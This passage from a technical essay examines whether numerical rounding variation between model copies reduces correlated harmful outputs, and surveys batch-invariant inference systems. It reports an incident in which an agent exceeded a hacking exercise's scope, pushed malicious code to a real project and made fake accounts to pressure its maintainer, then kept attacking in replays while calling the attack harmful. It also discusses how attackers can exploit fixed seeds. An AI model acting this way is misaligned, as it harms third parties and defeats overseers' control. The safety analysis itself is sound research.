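The categories are rough, so the table is more reliable as a ranking than as a set of exact rates. The unstable requests in the first three rows add up to about 132, slightly more than the 125 Larsen reports for the whole set with Llama 3.1 8B. The table also includes runs with random sampling, but the greedy flips are likely to fall mostly on the same kinds of request. A request that changes label easily under sampling probably has two leading options with similar logits, and rounding can change the greedy choice only when the leading logits are that close.

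Copyright requests also account for most of the harm in this data. Models complied fully in 45.9% of answers to the 112 copyright requests, equivalent to about 51 requests. Llama 3.1 8B's full-compliance rate across all 876 requests was 5.9%, equivalent to about 52 requests. If both figures describe the same answers, full compliance in this study mostly means reciting protected text. Disagreement between copies over song lyrics would do little to make the group safer against a request for help with a weapon.

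Hacking is an exception to the pattern, since about a fifth of those requests were unstable and many of them could cause real damage. Larsen also found that the requests each model complied with more often tended to be less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This somewhat supports the idea that variation is protective, because if much of a model's harm comes from requests on which its copies differ, some harmful answers come from prompts that would not make every copy fail. But the result again includes sampling at higher temperatures, which makes far more requests look borderline than rounding does.

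### From flip rates to a correlation

The formula derived earlier turns a disagreement rate d and a harmful share m into a correlation between copies:

correlation = 1 − d / (2m(1 − m))

If m is 6%, close to Llama 3.1 8B's rate of full compliance, the denominator is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113.

Larsen's flip rates can't be used directly as d, the chance that two runs disagree, because they measure the share of requests with any disagreement among five runs. If the five labels split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagree, and if they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Halving the flip rate therefore gives a fair approximation of d.

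The other adjustment concerns partial compliance. Many flips are between a refusal and a hedged answer, and whether those count depends on the definition of harm. When Larsen treated partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, a factor of 0.46. Applying the same factor at temperature zero gives, for Llama 3.1 8B,

d ≈ 0.051 × 0.5 × 0.46 ≈ 0.0117

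correlation ≈ 1 − 0.0117 / 0.113 ≈ 0.90

Kadadekar's corrected rate already compares pairs of conditions, so it can serve as d directly:

correlation ≈ 1 − 0.0016 / 0.113 ≈ 0.99

The table adds less favorable versions of both estimates.

| Measurement | Disagreement rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B, every change of label | 2.6% | 0.77 |
| Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B, full compliance only | 1.2% | 0.90 |
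| Larsen, Qwen 2.5 7B, full compliance only | 2.1% | 0.81 |
| Kadadekar, least stable of 15 models | 2.39% | 0.79 |
| Kadadekar, initial study before correction | 0.51% | 0.95 |
| Kadadekar, initial study after correction | 0.16% | 0.99 |

If the correlation between copies is ρ, the chance that a second copy does harm on a request where the first one did is m + ρ(1 − m). This is between 81% and 99% for correlations between 0.8 and 0.99, compared with 6% if the copies were independent. Using the earlier measure of effective sample size, ten such copies are equivalent to between 1.01 and 1.2 independent ones.

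The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The harmful share is 6% in every row. Kadadekar's models may differ from this. With the corrected flip rate, a share of 1% would give a correlation of 0.92, and a share of 20% would give 0.995.
- The factor of 0.46, which comes from all four models and all four temperatures together, also holds for each model at temperature zero.
- The labels are right. Errors by a judge or scorer usually look like disagreements, so they make the correlation seem lower than it is.
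- Separate test runs vary as much as separate copies on a live service. Copies in the same batch would agree more often, and copies on different types of chip would probably agree less often.
- The test prompts resemble the harmful requests that copies meet in use. A set with fewer copyright requests would probably have fewer flips, but also less compliance, so the correlation could move either way.

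The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 gives a correlation of about 0.5. This figure is rougher because the share of harmful answers may also change with temperature, but it shows how much more variety deliberate sampling produces. Even at this temperature, a harmful answer from one copy is a strong sign that another will give one too.

So premise 3, that the variation reaches the harmful decision, is true for a small group of prompts and false for most.

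### Rare harms that a single greedy run misses

Joshi and colleagues argue that a safety test with one greedy answer per prompt makes a model look more robust than it is, because the test cannot reveal harmful answers that the model gives only occasionally when sampling. For example, a harmful answer with a 1% chance per sample has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. A greedy test of the same prompt would miss it if the greedy answer was a refusal. In one of their examples, the greedy answer to a jailbreak prompt was safe, but 3 of 16 samples were harmful.

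They also give figures for whole models. For Llama 3.1 8B, greedy decoding produced a harmful answer on 6% of the attack prompts, while taking eight samples per prompt produced at least one on 32%. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the figures were 3% and 28%. From these and similar results, they conclude that greedy decoding misses the largest share of the risk in the models that look safest when tested that way.

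According to the caption, these patterns come from "our simulations", so the figures illustrate the argument but are weak evidence about the models themselves. The comparison is also between one greedy answer and eight sampled ones. Some of the increase comes from the extra attempts, because if a single harmful answer makes a prompt count as a failure, more attempts will produce more failures.

Measurements support a weaker version of the claim. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, with ten samples per prompt at each temperature. When the greedy answer was a coherent refusal, 91.9% of the answers sampled at temperature 2 were too. But depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Temperature 2 is far higher than most applications use. Some of the prompts were harmless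 and only looked dangerous, so not all of these answers did harm.

If each sample had independently failed to refuse 8.1% of the time, about 57% of the prompts would have produced at least one failure in ten samples. The actual shares were well below that, partly because the 8.1% includes incoherent text. The gap also suggests that the failures were concentrated on certain prompts, and that copies tend to fail on the same requests even at a very high temperature.

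Larsen's results also show that sampling can help a persistent attacker on some requests without making the average answer more harmful. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of 20 answers fully complied. For half of these, an attacker who kept repeating the request could expect to succeed within about two tries. Yet the average rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the models wrote less coherent answers.

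Rounding rarely exposes these hidden risks, because its effect is too small to close the logit gap between a likely refusal and a harmful answer with a 1% chance. A tester who repeated the greedy run a thousand times on a busy server would almost certainly see a refusal every time.

Joshi and colleagues are therefore right that greedy tests are a poor guide to how a product behaves when it samples its answers. If the copies decode greedily, a greedy test is appropriate, and repeating it a few times under different loads should find most of the prompts where rounding affects the answer. A provider should not expect this accidental variation to produce the variety that Joshi and colleagues value in sampling.

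Howard and colleagues propose a method that combines greedy decoding with sampling. The software starts by generating a greedy answer. If this begins like a refusal and continues as one, the user receives it. Otherwise the software discards it after a few tokens and samples an answer at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It would also make copies of a model respond more alike to requests that greedy decoding refuses, while their answers to other requests could still vary.

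### Repeated runs of a harmful agent

All of these experiments used single requests. An agent can do harm in the middle of a long task, after its copies have had much more time to diverge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides an unusually detailed example.

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake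 accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

So repeated runs of one model on one exercise did not all go wrong. If each run had an independent 21% chance of going out of bounds, the chance that all ten copies would do so is about one in 6 million, and the chance that at least one would is about 90%. If the ten copies always acted alike, both chances would be 21%. A single copy is enough to attack a software project, so the variation makes this kind of harm more likely.

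Replays of the worst run gave different results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work to fit it into their context. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so that it could not reach the real internet.

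Even with 16 such edits, the model went on with the attack in every sample observed. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Across whole runs, the model usually stayed within bounds, but copies that resumed from a summary containing a plan to attack nearly always carried it out unless the summary forbade it. Selection explains part of this contrast, since the replays began with a run that had already gone wrong. But the contrast suggests that variation can protect only before a copy settles on a harmful plan, so copies that start from a shared summary containing that plan would probably fail together.

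Neither the original runs nor the replays separate the effect of rounding from other sources of variation, so rounding may have contributed very little to the 9 in 43. Mythos 5 probably sampled its tokens, because Anthropic's strongest models stopped accepting a temperature setting months before the incident. The live internet could also respond differently each time in the original runs, as could the simulated tools in the replays. The researchers also averaged the replay results over random selections of edits.

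Järviniemi and colleagues also compared each model's actions with its answers to direct questions about the situation. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet it continued to attack when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models tested frequently showed this mismatch. A copy that reviews a plan can therefore reach a different conclusion from the copy that carries it out, even when repeating the task would produce the same attack.

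This difference is more useful than the one rounding provides, but it also has limits. When the summary contained less evidence, Mythos 5 often told the researchers that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer could also have added. A reviewing copy that made the same inference would approve the attack.

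The direct measurements of how rounding affects harmful behaviour cover small chat models, not agents like this one. Kadadekar's hand-checked flips came from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Larsen's largest model had 12 billion. Neither study let a model use tools or act over many steps. To measure the effect in agents, a researcher could run an open model greedily on harmful tasks in a simulated environment that always responds to the same action in the same way. Half of the runs would use ordinary kernels under varying load, and half batch-invariant ones. Any difference in harmful actions between repeated runs with the ordinary kernels could then come only from the arithmetic.

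The correlation between runs could be considerably different for harmful actions by agents than the 0.8 to 0.99 estimated for refusals. The software agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested at temperature zero had a correlation of only about 0.4 between runs, although differences in how their tools behaved may have lowered it. If agents' harmful actions vary as much as their successful software fixes, accidental variation would matter more for those actions than for refusals.

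## Batch-invariant inference and the removal of accidental variation

Premise 5 assumes that servers still produce accidental variation. If they don't, it can't protect against simultaneous failures. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed how to remove the variation, and other groups have since greatly reduced the overhead of doing so.

### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel always adds numbers in the same order, whereas ordinary kernels use whichever order is fastest for the batch. Thinking Machines Lab had to change only the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

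The normalization kernel always gives each token's list to a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

For matrix multiplication, the programmer compiles one configuration, with one tile size, one tensor-core instruction and no split-K, and uses it for every shape. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel built this way was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, with the worst losses at very small batch sizes. Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss on one of the multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, where NVIDIA's library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the invariant kernel at 194 trillion.

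Attention is harder to make batch-invariant, because long texts often need split-KV, which divides the stored keys and values among several cores. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces rather than their number. With a size of 256, 1,000 stored tokens always split into 256, 256, 256 and 232. With a fixed number of pieces, the same token's sum could split in different places. For example, four pieces would each be 250 long for a token that attends to 1,000 stored tokens, but 300 long if the server processed that token as part of a 1,200-token prompt.

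The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. To ensure this, the new keys and values are written into the cache before attention runs over one continuous list, so the 80 cached and 48 new tokens in the earlier example always make four blocks.

These changes made the thousand answers about Richard Feynman identical. Thinking Machines Lab tested the speed separately, with Qwen3-8B writing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42.

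### Cheaper methods

vLLM and SGLang soon offered batch-invariant modes of their own. Their main drawback is that all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels, so one customer who needs repeatable output slows down everyone else. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second with ordinary kernels. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415.

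LLM-42 leaves the ordinary kernels in place. It generates several dozen tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in a pass of fixed shape, which always rounds the same way. If the two versions match, the user receives the tokens. Otherwise, LLM-42 keeps the text before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. LLM-42 checks only requests for deterministic output, so with one such request among 11, the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

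LLM-42 is less attractive when every request needs the guarantee. It also wastes more work on mixtures of experts. Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded 24% of the tokens it had generated the fast way with the dense Qwen3-32B, but 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts of similar size. They suggest that changes in the router's choice of experts may explain the difference.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch shape fixed and relies on the position invariance that most ordinary kernels already have. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every decode batch with dummy tokens to the same size, 256 in their tests. On three large mixture-of-experts models, it achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which was itself up to 74% below ordinary vLLM. But padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With only one, CoRun was slower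 than the invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64, so it suits large offline jobs better than a chat service with changing traffic.

The general method with the lowest overhead so far is *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026). It starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Variation enters when the server software switches kernels or kernel settings depending on the batch. Detent analyzes the code that makes this choice, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can affect the choice, and holds them constant. For Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, it had to fix six values. It also picks the fastest constants for the traffic the provider expects. Tuned this way, Detent took 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary servers, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. This advantage can disappear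 if the traffic changes and the constants don't. In the worst mismatch, Detent took more than four times as long as it would have with the right constants.

DeepSeek built batch invariance into a large model's software from the beginning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on the model, the same kernels give identical bits in pre-training, in later training and when the model answers requests. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with its own and mostly stopped using split-K. It wrote two kernels for attention, one that handles a whole text on a single core and another that spreads a text over several cores so that fewer sit idle at the end of a batch. The second kernel adds numbers in the same order as the first, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits in the result. The report calls the remaining overhead for attention negligible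 but gives no figure.

### What the guarantees cover

A server's results can be invariant to batch size and still change for other reasons. Qin and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by comparing complete lists of logits bit by bit, as they had for the default settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations they tried in batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons, and so did one of two SGLang configurations. The other SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, because it uses different attention algorithms for the two phases.

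On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category. When only the batch changed, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched, compared with 70 and 81 under the default settings. One cause was a kernel that uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to mask distant tokens. This also changes how the kernel divides its work, so another user's long document could change the rounding for a short request. Qin and colleagues say such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, and most would not change the generated text. Xin and colleagues found no failures in either program's deterministic mode on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so whether the variation is fully removed depends on the model.

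Qin and colleagues' alternative, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that two requests with the same prompt and the same random state get the same logits, however the server schedules, batches or caches them. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and Vosti runs only dense models on one GPU. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right, since a server that always returned zeros would satisfy the same definition.

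None of these systems promises the same bits on different types of chip. Most also require a fixed number of GPUs per copy, but Zhang and colleagues, who showed that this number affects the output, designed kernels that avoid the dependence. The kernels add the numbers in a fixed tree, such as

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

The rounding is the same whether one GPU computes the whole tree, two compute half each, or four compute a pair each. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) mentions a library, RepDL, that goes further and keeps results identical across machines by enforcing correct rounding and a fixed order of operations.

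The costs in the table come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they give only a rough ranking.

| System | What stays the same | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invariant kernels for vLLM | Output in any batch | 1.6 times the running time | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Output in any batch, with exceptions on some models | 24% to 36% less throughput on a small model | Gond and colleagues |
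| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Output in any batch, with exceptions on some models | Up to 74% less throughput on large models | Zhao and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Text of the requests that ask for it | About 2% less throughput with one such request in 11 | Gond and colleagues |
| CoRun | Text for a given prompt and seed | Usually slower than ordinary vLLM, much faster than its invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues |
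| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Bits in training and in use | "Minimal", with no overall figure | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Vosti | Logits under any scheduling or caching, with a proof | Slower than ordinary vLLM and SGLang | Qin and colleagues |
| Detent | Output in any batch while its constants stay fixed | 4% to 17% more time per token | Xin and colleagues |

With batch invariance, a mixed fleet therefore still varies, but only between groups of copies. Copies on the same kind of chip, with the same software and settings, round identically at every load, so the chance q that two of them follow the same arithmetic path rises to 1. Copies on another kind of chip form another group. Detent can add more groups if a provider tunes its servers for different kinds of traffic. In one test, its settings for light and heavy traffic produced different texts for some prompts.

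### How widely providers use it

Most services' outputs probably still vary. vLLM and SGLang leave their deterministic modes off by default, and Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was "largely confined to debugging and verification". They thought cost and engineering effort might be why. Anthropic and Google promise only that answers at temperature zero will be mostly repeatable.

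DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest exception among large models, though its report describes DeepSeek's kernels, not how its public service behaves. A company that downloads an open model and runs it with ordinary kernels still gets the usual variation, regardless of how the developer trained the model.

The cost argument against batch-invariant inference has weakened quickly since September 2025. Even a 4% slowdown costs a lot of money on a large service, so providers may not accept it for every customer. But a provider could now remove accidental variation in a software update, for reasons unrelated to safety, and a safety argument that depends on that variation would no longer hold.

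An engineer can also bring variation back to a whole server by accident, by installing one kernel that hasn't been checked for batch invariance. AI agents now write GPU kernels, and developers' tests check these kernels for correctness and speed but not batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* reports that 19 of 83 published agent-written kernels broke batch invariance. When the researchers made invariance a condition of acceptance, the share of new kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept about 92% of their speed advantage.

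### Why developers want identical bits

The strongest commercial reason is reinforcement learning, in which the mismatch between the server program and the training program can make training collapse. Because the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same answer y, and the ratio

w = p_training(y) / p_server(y)

moves away from 1. Developers can multiply each adjustment by w to correct for this, a technique called importance weighting, or they can remove the difference.

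Thinking Machines Lab compared the options by training an eight-billion-parameter model on math problems. Without a correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through. With importance weighting, training went smoothly, and the KL divergence between the two programs stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. When the two programs produced identical bits, the divergence stayed at exactly zero, and training was smooth without any correction.

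Xin and colleagues got a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a training recipe known to collapse in bf16. With ordinary kernels, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matched kernels, the reward reached 0.843 by step 600, but each token took 18% longer. The result shows that rounding alone can ruin a training run, but because this recipe is a worst case, it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

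Getting identical bits on every run also makes faults easier to find. If a large training run suddenly goes wrong, an engineer can repeat it exactly and search for the step that caused the problem. DeepSeek gives this as a reason for its kernels, along with consistent behavior in later training.

Batch-invariant inference also helps with evaluation. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 grade-school math problems through ordinary SGLang with greedy decoding at three levels of load. The text of the answer varied with load on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16 of these, respectively. Accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points for each model, but a developer comparing two versions of a model problem by problem could mistake some of these changes for an effect of the new version.

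Gond and colleagues include safety audits among the tasks that need repeatable output. But if a provider audits a model with batch-invariant kernels and then serves customers with ordinary ones, the audit tests only one arithmetic path, while customers' requests take many. A borderline prompt that the model refused in the audit may therefore occasionally succeed in use. The provider should also serve customers with the invariant kernels, or repeat the audit with the ordinary kernels under varying load.

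An outside auditor who has the weights can also check what a provider ran by running a prompt again and comparing the output. Any difference points to a changed model or a tampered answer. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built for such checks. Its deterministic matrix-multiplication kernels keep 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's library on recent GPUs. But an auditor may not need special kernels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that ordinary inference gave identical bits whenever the inputs, GPU type, software, number format and number of GPUs per copy were the same. A provider could therefore keep its fast kernels and record the conditions of each run, though on a busy server the record would have to include the batch shape at every token and the state of the cache.

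### The dispute over determinism

Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation as a defect that engineers can understand and remove. In its view, small unexplained differences hide real bugs. It rejects as "defeatism" an attitude it describes as common among engineers, that a system which already works with probabilities can tolerate a little more randomness.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic inference. They say that a model represents a distribution over answers, and that reducing it to a single answer per prompt hides its uncertainty, its alternative ways of solving a problem and its rare harmful outputs. They also object that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once someone has found it. This security objection is the one that bears on copies, because an attacker who discovers a working prompt could use it against every copy with the same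 configuration and expect it to work each time until the provider changes something.

The objection is correct for greedy copies, but accidental variation gives them little protection. By the estimates in the previous section, a prompt that makes one greedy copy do harm makes a second one do harm between 81% and 99% of the time. Removing the variation raises that to 100%, but it also stops some borderline exploits that used to work occasionally. The defender gains the same repeatability as the attacker. A developer who receives a report of a harmful answer can reproduce it, change the model and confirm that the prompt no longer works, without wondering whether the second result was luck.

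Joshi and colleagues object mostly to greedy decoding, which batch-invariant kernels do not require. A provider can choose separately whether the decoder draws tokens at random and whether the arithmetic depends on the load. *Stochastic CHAOS* separates intended randomness from numerical noise and says that variation between runs should reflect "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise". Thinking Machines Lab wants repeatable arithmetic but does not object to sampling, which its own reinforcement learning depends on. The two sides disagree about what to optimize for, but neither gives a reason to preserve rounding differences for their own sake.

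### Variation by design

Copies can vary while the arithmetic stays exact if each one samples with a different seed and the provider records the seeds. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang does this. For every candidate token, a hash function turns the seed into a number u_i between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same seed and input. The sampler converts it into what statisticians call Gumbel noise, adds the noise to the logit and takes the highest total. In the notation used earlier, it picks the token with the largest

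z_i + T · G_i, where G_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

This gives each token exactly its softmax probability at temperature T. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the result is greedy decoding.

The formula allows planned and accidental variation to be compared directly, since both move logits relative to each other. The difference between two Gumbel values has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. In the small dense model measured earlier, the typical shift from rounding in bf16 was 0.084. Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore moves the logit gap about 22 times as far as rounding did. A provider that wanted only as much variation as rounding produces could set the temperature to about 0.05. At that setting, a runner-up token that trails by 0.1 would be chosen about 12% of the time, and one that trails by 3.12, the median gap in another small model, would practically never be chosen.

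The size of the noise matters for shared failures because larger noise affects more prompts. The rough estimate of the correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests was 0.90 at temperature zero and about 0.5 at a temperature of 1. But sampling can lower quality on tasks with one right answer, and when one copy is enough to cause harm, it makes it more likely that at least one will. A provider can weigh these drawbacks when setting the temperature, whereas the amount of rounding noise depends on the traffic.

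Planned variation is also more independent between copies than accidental variation. Five graders in the same batch usually make identical rounding errors, but with five different seeds they draw different random numbers, even in neighboring rows. CoRun ties the random numbers to the request rather than its row in the batch, so a grader's draws stay the same when other requests finish and it moves to another row. For a given prompt, the copies are then independent, as the correlation formula assumes. They can still share a strong tendency to do harm on that prompt, and changing the seeds does not remove it.

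Batch-invariant inference lets an auditor keep a much shorter record. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers to math problems at a temperature of 1, then repeated them in different batches and with different parts of the text in the cache. All 512 matched bit for bit on each of three models with up to 70 billion parameters. To find out why one copy out of a thousand leaked a file, an auditor could replay that copy's output from its prompt, its seed, the server's settings and a log of what its tools returned.

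This works only if the software applies the seeds consistently. Xin and colleagues found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded answers changed in all 20 test settings in which another request in the batch decoded greedily or used top-p. The answers did not change when every request sampled with a temperature.

The provider should also choose the seeds itself and keep them unpredictable. If users can set them, an attacker whose prompt succeeds in 1% of samples must try about 100 seeds on average to find one that works. On a batch-invariant server, that prompt and seed will then work every time.

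Using a default seed out of habit is just as dangerous. Many developers use 42, which is partly why Gond and colleagues chose the name LLM-42. On an ordinary server, changes in load would eventually make some copies with that seed produce different text. On a batch-invariant server, a thousand copies with the same prompt, settings and seed would write identical text, even at a temperature of 1.
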